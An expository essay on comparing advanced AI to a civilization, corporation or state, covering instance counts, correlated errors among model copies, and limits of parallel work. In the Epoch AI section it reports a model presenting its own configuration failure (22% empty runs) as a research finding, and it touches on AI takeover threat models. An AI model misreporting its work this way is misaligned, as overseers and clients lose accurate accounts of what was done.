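# Comparing advanced AI to a civilization, a firm or a state: what it shows about abilities and goals

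## What the comparison claims and who makes it

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often explain it by comparing it to a large group of humans, such as a civilization, country, corporation or state. Such a comparison is a *collective analogy*. The writer uses something familiar about the group to infer something less familiar about the machine. Some of these inferences concern *capability*, or what a system could bring about if it tried. Others concern *motivation*, or the goals it does try to bring about. Writers often use the same analogy for both, but an argument that works for one can fail completely for the other.

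Much of the comparison's appeal comes from how AI models run. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as there are computers to hold them. At any moment one copy may be drafting a contract while another debugs a program and thousands more chat with strangers. It is unclear whether to picture this as one person in many places or as a population. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of how models behave under different ideas of what "I" refers to, notes that a human exists as exactly one self at a time, while a language model need not, because people can copy its parameters onto many machines.

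Plants may be a better guide than people to what counts as one AI. The essay *The Pando Problem* is named after an aspen grove in Utah, where some 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from a single root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that the others stay up if it is cut down. In another sense the whole grove is one organism, by some estimates the largest on Earth at 6,600 tons. The essay warns that human habits of counting individuals lead people to overrate how stable and goal-directed an AI system is, and also to underrate how far separate copies might act together because they share the same training.

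### Models, instances and agents

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use *model* to mean an abstract function that is completely defined by its architecture (the layout of the network) and its weights (the numbers learned in training). A model does not change during a conversation, and it does nothing until someone runs it. An *instance* is one running copy, with its own task and working memory.

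"Running copy" can mean two things. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model over some period, from the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation on whatever hardware does the work. In practice, the two often don't match. A provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once, so counting chips does not give the number of virtual instances. The virtual instance is the one that resembles a worker with a job to do, so "instance" refers to it from here on.

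Philosophers also disagree about which of these things, if any, is a mind. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which persists even if the provider switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which ends when the model changes. This disagreement matters little when asking how much work a system can do, but it matters more when asking whose goals are in question.

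An *agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions. Today that usually means one instance with tools such as a web browser or the ability to run code. Being an agent is sometimes confused with being many agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law and AI, finds that the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission both make this mistake when they define "agentic" AI as several coordinated agents. According to the paper, a system is agentic because it runs in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. A single model that runs in such a loop, with permission to alter a live database, is highly agentic. Conversely, a million instances answering unrelated questions do not add up to one large agent just because they run in the same building.

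### Three forms of superintelligence

Most discussions of AI as a collective go back to a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a person operating at ten times normal speed, who would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time.

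A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present mind or group across many very general domains. No existing organization qualifies, but corporations show how a group can do what no individual could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone, which a corporation can do because the job splits into pieces that individual people can handle.

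A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. AISafety.info gives the example of Einstein inventing general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to do.

These distinctions show the limits of the corporate comparison. However many people a firm hires, it will never write an operating system in one minute or reach an insight that none of its staff is able to have. An AI system could in principle have all three advantages. Bostrom also thinks that any one form could eventually build the other two, so that they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can ultimately achieve.

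Bostrom defines collective superintelligence relative to the performance of groups in the early twenty-first century, and grants that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. A large company outperforms any living person on a great many tasks and still does not count. A group must therefore meet a much higher standard than a single mind to be called superintelligent, so an author who compares an AI to a civilization should say which standard applies.

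### From corporations to a country of geniuses

In an early version of the comparison, *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that artificial agents already live among us in the form of corporations. Most later versions run the other way and liken AI to a firm, a state or a civilization. Kuipers took the definition of an agent from a standard AI textbook (anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators) and argued that corporations meet it. They have goals, make plans and spend resources on carrying them out. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads of their staff. As evidence that a large firm is an agent distinct from even its most powerful member, Kuipers cited Apple's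 dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The wider category of such agents includes governments, unions and churches.

Kuipers used the comparison to argue that society has to work out the rights and responsibilities of corporations. He thought the risk of a robot takeover very small. He also listed ways a corporation differs from a person. It probably has no consciousness, and therefore no conscience, and it borrows its imagination from its employees. Later writers instead used institutions as evidence about AI, and some called firms misaligned superintelligences. The research group AI Impacts is more careful. Its *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats institutions as a possible example of intelligence that people have constructed and that exceeds their own, and leaves open how much the differences from digital AI matter.

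Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applied the idea to AI systems. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks. Ngo argues that whoever builds an AGI will have strong reasons to copy it, and good reasons to let the copies share what they learn. It may then make sense to treat all the copies as one system, a "collective AGI". He gives the example of humans, who took over the world from chimpanzees because millions of them accumulated a culture, not because any single human was clever enough to do it.

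Ngo then compares such a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level intellectual work, and asks which is safer. The collective might be easier to understand from outside, since its members have to communicate in a common language. It might also be harder to retrain, because a trainer cannot easily tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. Ngo expects the collective to be less goal-directed than the single system, since its members may pursue different goals, but adds that competition among them could still make the group behave dangerously. Ngo has no firm preference between the two. The comparison is informative because both systems do the same amount of work, so any difference in danger has to come from how they are put together.

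The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set out what he meant by "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. It is a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, to the point of proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch.
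- It has every channel open to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them by itself, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
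- The computers that trained it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow them down.
- The instances can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues would, perhaps with extra training for groups of specialists.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though the first four properties describe one very gifted remote employee and only the last two make it a country. In Bostrom's terms, the definition requires quality, speed and numbers together, which is much more demanding than requiring a large group of clever people. It leaves out the system's goals, except that a model that takes on tasks and asks for clarification sounds like a willing worker.

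In the 2024 essay, Amodei treats the country as, in effect, a supply of labour. He asks how quickly it would solve hard problems in biology, medicine and economic development, and rejects both the view that everything would change within days and the view that extra intelligence would add very little. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from more of them once it has run out of planes.

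In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with groups of humans. They place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI far exceeds that level, though authors disagree about how far. Under the paper's definition, an ASI must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes systems that excel in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. They note that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances, and they set the threshold this high partly to avoid having to decide whether such a system is an individual or a group.

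They then put figures on it. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010, which is roughly the effort of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. It should also be at least ten times faster, finishing the experts' decade of work in a year at most. The definition specifies 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so a standard of "better than humans" would keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer, which experts with 2010 technology cannot do. Fixing a year also removes a similar weakness in Bostrom's standard for collectives, which depends on what counts as the present. Since nobody will ever run the contest, applying the definition means judging an AI's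 results against what real research fields and firms have achieved in a decade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, are lukewarm about the civilization comparison. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the objection that an AI would have to become a whole civilization before it could be dangerous. They reply that this intuition comes from experience with humans, and that one AI might be dramatically more capable than any human. If numbers did turn out to matter, they argue, copying would supply them quickly, and they offer a rough count of the instances already running. But they add in a note that they "don't put much weight on this analogy", because they doubt that individual instances will ever much resemble individual humans.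 In their view the danger does not depend on how many instances there are, so showing that a million instances fall short of a million people would not refute them.

### A yardstick, a mechanism or a motive

These authors compare AI to human groups for different purposes. For Genewein and colleagues, the comparison is mostly a measure of ability. They express an AI's output in tens of thousands of experts, as one expresses an engine's in horsepower, and the unit doesn't describe what is inside the system. One supports such a claim by comparing results, whether the system is organized like a research institute or like a single enormous mind.

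Other writers use the comparison to describe how a system works inside. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social, even within one model. They point to earlier experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning tends to turn into a debate between distinct perspectives that question and correct one another, a pattern they call a "society of thought". When the experimenters strengthened the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems changed too, which is decent evidence that the debate contributes to reasoning in those models. Evans and colleagues also forecast that machine intelligence as a whole will grow like a city and that a single dominant mind may never exist. The experiments support this forecast much less, since one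 model wrote all the voices in each debate.

The comparison can also be used to predict what an AI will want, but Kuipers declined to make that inference. He held that corporations have a drive to survive because they compete, and those that fail to protect their wealth disappear. Humans design robots, he added, and a robot may or may not have such a drive. The firm's history is the reason for ascribing this goal to it, and a machine with equal abilities need not share that history.

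Evidence for one use of the comparison is not evidence for the others. A system might match the output of a large corporation while working nothing like one. Another might be organized into departments and managers but produce less than a single good engineer. We could not infer from either fact whether the system wanted to expand.

Amodei's two essays show how easily a reader can move from one use of the comparison to another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the six properties almost word for word, but this time he asked readers to imagine a literal country and consider whether it was hostile or shared our values. Fortune (2026) opened its report on the essay by presenting the country as a possible national security threat. The definition had not changed, but a comparison first used to measure scientific work now described a foreign power, and readers have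 expectations about what foreign powers want. Amodei encourages the association by observing that the world has worried about conquest by human countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Those examples show that a state with enough power can be dangerous if it chooses to be. But people also feared those two states because of what their governments had said and done, and a list of abilities contains no evidence of that kind.

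Amodei concedes that the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien, and he calls the "if it chose to" part the key question. When he addresses it, he mostly stops using the comparison to a country and reasons from how developers train models and how the models have behaved in tests.

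## How many minds an AI system amounts to

Comparing an AI system with a country requires some idea of how many people the system is equivalent to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, but does not derive the figure. Deriving such a figure requires a few quantities that outsiders can roughly estimate, and one assumption that matters more than any of them.

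### The calculation

The number of instances of a model that can run at once is the computing power a developer can spend on running it, divided by the computing power one instance needs. Multiplying that number by an instance's speed and working hours, each relative to a person's, gives the equivalent number of human workers.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take one million instances running at 10 times human speed. They can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works 40:

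1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000,000

The million instances therefore supply the labour of 42 million full-time workers, if each instance equals one worker apart from its speed and hours. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, they would supply the labour of 420 million. The calculation also assumes that the instances are always busy. An instance that spends half its time waiting for a laboratory result or an email reply does half the work.

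### Published estimates

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were running in August 2025. They compare this to a small nation. They don't explain how they reached the figure, and it counts running copies but doesn't measure how much work those copies do.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures work in tokens instead of counting instances. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. A count of tokens per day already includes speed and working hours, so it doesn't matter whether the hardware runs a few fast instances or many slow ones.

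Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median estimate of 19 trillion.

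The estimate becomes much shakier at the next step, which is to decide how many tokens make up a human working day. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person one hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000. These methods differ by a factor of up to 800 for the same hardware, so most of the uncertainty comes from how machine work is converted into human work.

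Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same approach to count AI researchers. They put OpenAI's volume at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so one developer could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They give a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a factor of ten either way. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes future AI systems that match top human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

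According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If everyone else had used their chips the same way, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would rise to roughly 47 to 70 million worldwide. That is about the population of Amodei's imagined country, but these workers could do only what GPT-5 could do.

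*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AGI arrives. These figures describe how many the hardware could support. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) starts from demand instead, predicting adoption one use at a time for AI systems with enough agency, personality and intelligence to be natural candidates for moral concern. It estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. It argues that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit and that the number depends more on how many such systems people want.

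### Copying and population growth

A human population grows by producing infants, who need about two decades of care and schooling before they can do skilled work. An AI developer only has to train a model once. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the trained model as an "adult" that its owner can copy at once, so growth that takes humans hundreds of years can happen in minutes. They conclude that soon after the first AI exists that could take over the world with a million instances, a million instances will be running. This seems right if the developer already owns the computers to run them, but the conclusion is weaker if the model is so expensive to run that its owner can afford only a few instances at first.

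Genewein and colleagues point out that one can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so the new instance starts with the original's experience as well as its skills. A developer could train a single specialist, run thousands of copies while there is work for them, and stop them afterwards without losing anything. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that learning makes to their weights, whereas human colleagues have to explain things to one another. But Genewein and colleagues note that a record of what another agent saw and did is sometimes not enough for an agent to learn how to make decisions itself.

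Once every available computer is in use, the AI population can grow only as fast as computing power does. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reflects this limit by defining an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If this rate held for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. That could be enough to run more instances than there are people for every one that can run today.

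Small errors in the yearly rate compound into large ones over a decade. If effective compute grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, the ten-year factor would be about 10 million, a thousand times smaller. Genewein and colleagues stress that each of the three rates could be too high or too low. They also caution that investors may not keep multiplying their spending, that more advanced models may need much more computing power per instance, and that developers may use much of the new capacity for research or for generating training data. The threefold figure for algorithms also comes from the cost of training a model to a given standard, whereas the number of instances depends on the cost of running one. Studies have found similar gains in running costs, but not yet over a full decade.

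Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending does not grow. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This is a firmer basis for expecting very large numbers of instances than growth in spending, because it does not require ever larger data centres. But the lower cost applies only to work that AI can already do, and adding instances of a model does not give it new abilities.

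### What one instance is worth at work

The illustration's figure of 42 million workers holds only if each instance equals one worker. Researchers have begun to test this on real jobs.

The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects. Evaluators count how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 41.3% at its high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Three other models in the same comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

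That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and it changes what a headcount means. In 2025, a million instances were a million workers who could finish almost none of the jobs a client might send. When one instance fails at a project, its copies will often fail too, so more instances cannot make up for the failures. Multiplying 42 million by 0.413 to get 17 million workers is therefore misleading. The full headcount probably applies to some kinds of work and a headcount near zero to others. A client who cannot tell in advance which is which also has to pay somebody to check.

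Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count the results of the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as failure. The two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study.

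*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the follow-up in November, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem in a workforce that is supposed to check its own work.

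These tests may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

Counting an instance as one worker can also greatly understate its abilities. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few human professionals could do either. But the same generation of models also mistook a botched experiment for a discovery. No single ratio of instances to workers fits both facts,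 so a headcount is only meaningful for a specified kind of work.

### Why a million copies do not give a million opinions

Even if each instance did equal a good worker, a million copies of one model would still differ from a million people, and the difference would show when they all answered the same question.

Averaging many estimates works well when the errors are independent, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. A formula from survey statistics, usually credited to Leslie Kish, measures the loss. If *n* estimates have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then their average is as good as the average of

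n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. To see why, let σ² be the variance of one estimate's error. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*, while the average of *n* correlated ones has variance (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. With *r* at 0, *n* copies are worth *n*. With *r* at 1, they are worth one. In between, the value can never exceed 1/*r*, however many copies there are. At *r* = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimates, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a million are worth about five.

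Measured correlations between AI models are higher than 0.2. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were worth 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, so 30 such answers would be worth 1.65 independent ones. The error of a team of 30 copies was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the answers had been independent and right on average for each question, it would have been at least 74% lower. The copies answered separately, so their shared error came from the model's own bias on each question and not from influence on one another. Most of these models were small, and larger ones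 may do better at estimation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine bigger models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Choosing models from different companies helped very little, since the three most correlated pairs each came from two companies.

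People also make shared mistakes. Kohli applied the same formula to samples of ten human annotators and found each sample worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. A country of human geniuses would also contain far fewer independent opinions than inhabitants, but a country of copies of a single model would contain fewer still.

Other recent measurements also show that models tend to fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a multiple-choice test, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 leading models and found that all of them failed together on 5.2% of the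 questions, while a statistical model of their correlations predicted 2.3%. A single figure for *r* may therefore understate how often all models fail together on the hardest questions.

More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. Two models from different developers, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

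The limit given by the formula applies to pooled judgment, not to divided labour. A million copies that each translate a different document produce a million translations, whatever the value of *r*. But the copies still share errors. If the model misreads a certain idiom, it will do so in every document where the idiom appears, whereas human translators would make different mistakes. A copy that proofreads the translations may miss the error too. When a machine can check the answer, as with a formal proof, correlation matters less because one correct attempt is enough. How much division of labour and checking can raise a group's output depends on how the group is organized, which the next section covers.

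### Which unit to count

All of these estimates depend on a choice about what counts as one AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how awkward that choice can be. The Claude app on a phone offers to speed up the owner's home internet, and the owner taps "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to look for nearby access points. The owner's Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude that approved the route. The paper asks how many AI actors the story contains.

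The number of Claudes depends on what counts as one. There is one set of weights and one conversation with the customer, but there are eighteen instances, each with its own memory and its own part of the job. Counting by task gives one Claude if the task is to fix the internet, and many more if every access point is a separate assignment.

The right unit depends on the reason for counting. The number of instances is a guide to how much work a system can do, and the number of tokens is a better one. For pooled judgment, it is better to count different sets of weights, though even this overstates the number of independent judgments, because different models make many of the same mistakes. The 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were as numerous as the people of a small nation, but they shared one set of weights, so for pooled judgment they counted as little more than one person.

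Arbel and colleagues consider a third purpose, holding someone responsible. They distinguish *thin* identity, which ties each AI action to a human who answers for it, from *thick* identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. Deterring AIs directly through law requires thick identity, because penalizing the wrong AI deters nobody. Neither weights nor instances reliably provide it. A cluster of agents may be pursuing one goal or several conflicting ones. A later section takes up the separate question of whether copies of a model have the same goals.

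Arbel and colleagues propose creating the unit by law. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. AIs need such resources for almost any goal, so those in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent. No A-corp exists yet, and the prediction depends on AIs being able to tell which other AIs share their goals. Under the proposal, a court would not need to decide how many minds an A-corp contained, because the company would be a single defendant whether it had ten instances or a million.

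## What organizing many minds adds

Ten translators can finish a book in about a tenth of the time one would need, because each can take different chapters. Ten mathematicians gain much less by sharing a proof in which every step depends on the one before. Work that several people can do at the same time is *parallel*, and work whose steps must follow one another is *serial*. Most large jobs contain both, and how much a group can add depends on the mix.

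### The speed-up formula

Computer engineers have a formula for mixed jobs, known as Amdahl's law, which Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply to teams of AI agents. Suppose a job would take one ordinary worker a day. Let *p* be the share of the job that workers can split, and *N* the number of workers. The serial part takes 1 − *p* of a day no matter how many people are available, while the parallel part takes *p*/*N* of a day. If each worker is also *k* times as fast as an ordinary one, both parts shrink by a factor of *k*. The speed-up *S* is the original day divided by the new total:

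*S* = *k* ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

If workers can split 95% of a job, 19 of them working at ordinary speed finish it 10 times as fast as one would. A hundred finish it 17 times as fast, a thousand 19.6 times and a million 20 times. The other 5% must be done in sequence and still takes a twentieth of the original time, so no number of workers can finish the job more than 20 times as fast. If workers can split only half the job, the limit is twice as fast.

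Extra speed has no such ceiling, because *k* multiplies the whole result. If each of the million workers is ten times as fast, the speed-up is 200-fold. A job that would take one person ten years would then take less than three weeks, compared with six months for a million people at ordinary speed.

A firm or a state can raise *N* by hiring, but it can do very little about *k*. It can recruit quick people and give them computers, which speed up steps such as arithmetic, but nobody it could hire thinks ten times as fast as a normal person for months on end. Yudkowsky argues in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, that corporations are no faster than the people in them because "speed does not parallelize". An AI's speed depends on hardware and software, which its developer can change. Computer components are about ten million times faster than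 neurons, according to the summary of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 5*, but a model performs so many operations per word that its thinking speeds up by much less. People who picture an AI as a country will therefore tend to underestimate it on serial work, which a country would have to do at human speed.

Large organizations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than any other person could, and the company contributes only the procedures it worked out beforehand, over months or years.

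A fast mind can also do a group's work by taking the parts one after another, but a group cannot do a fast mind's serial work, where each step depends on the last. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a speed-based system can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The guide considers a possible exception because a group's members bring different knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could try different approaches at different times.

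The formula describes a job of fixed size, so it leaves out the benefit of taking on more jobs. A million workers with a million separate jobs can finish them all in the time one worker needs to finish one. Also, *k* applies only to steps that the workers perform themselves, so a faster AI doesn't shorten the wait for a chemical reaction.

### What corporations can and cannot do

Yudkowsky's Arbital article uses the same distinction to judge how far corporations exceed individuals. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because specialists can work on most of the parts at once, as with a smartphone. The article counts corporations as strongly superhuman on tasks like this.

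By contrast, a company the size of Microsoft might have decided to play Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best professionals. It could have searched its staff for the strongest player and let that person choose the moves. It would probably have played little better than that one employee, because the tens of thousands of others would have had almost nothing to add, and it would have lost to the world champion.

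A 1999 chess game came close to testing this. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he later said that the game had taken more effort than any other. The World Team had a day for each move and advice from several strong young players, and it evidently played far better than a typical voter could have. One game cannot show where the limit lies, but this one fits the view that in such games a group can approach the level of its best members much more easily than it can surpass them.

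Arbital puts corporate strategy in the same class as Go. It argues that firms are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a firm is following. Prediction markets can combine people's forecasts of events that can soon be checked, but nobody has found a similar way to combine their strategic judgment. The article offers no data to support its claim about firms, and a firm may choose a poor plan because its managers disagree about what they want. But if the claim is roughly right, calling an AI "as capable as a large corporation" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI designs airliners as well as Boeing does, or that it plans as well as Boeing's board, which would take much less ability.

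### Whether more minds can replace a better one

A group could make up for the limits of its members by producing a great many ideas and keeping the best. A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the group can always recognize its best idea. The expected quality of that idea then depends only on how many ideas the group has:

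| Number of ideas | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

The gains shrink because the bell curve's tail falls steeply. The chance that an idea lies *x* standard deviations above average falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>, so the best of *n* ideas improves only about as fast as √(2 ln *n*). Going from a thousand ideas to a million raises the best one by 1.6 standard deviations.

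Suppose a better thinker has ideas that are on average two standard deviations above the group's, with the same spread. The best of that thinker's thousand ideas has an expected quality of 5.2, which beats the group's best of a million. If the gap is seven standard deviations, the group needs around 400 billion ideas before it can expect one as good as the better thinker's average. Under this model, a group can make up for a modest gap in quality by having more ideas, but a large gap requires an impractical number of them. Ten thousand average physicists with one idea each would expect a best idea about 3.9 standard deviations above average, so whether they could have found general relativity depends on how much further above average that idea was.

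The model also assumes that the group always picks its best idea. If the correlation between an idea's apparent quality and its real quality is 0.5, the expected quality of the idea the group picks is only half as far above average. A million ideas then yield 2.4 standard deviations, slightly less than a hundred ideas yield with perfect judgement. Mathematics is a favourable field for large groups because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The blog's host notes in the introduction to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam 2026) that a large swarm of agents working in parallel is widely credited with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Business strategy is much less favourable, since results may take years and have many possible causes.

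Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, and if the correlation between them is *r*, the benefit of picking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). But the calculation also treats every idea as a separate draw, whereas scientists build on one another's results, and a long series of modest improvements can produce a result that no single draw would have. If the distribution of quality has a fatter tail than the bell curve, large numbers of ideas are also worth much more than the table suggests.

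The history of science is not clear evidence against large groups of minds. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably grown about as much. Goetz blamed poor organization, since researchers in a field can read only so many papers. Others replied that the early scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One commenter, who worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom thick), said the first prize-winning experiment had been fairly simple, while a publishable result a few years later required stacking several flawless layers in exactly the right positions. Goetz's figures don't show which explanation is correct, and if the easy discoveries had already been made, the decline would also affect a single brilliant mind.

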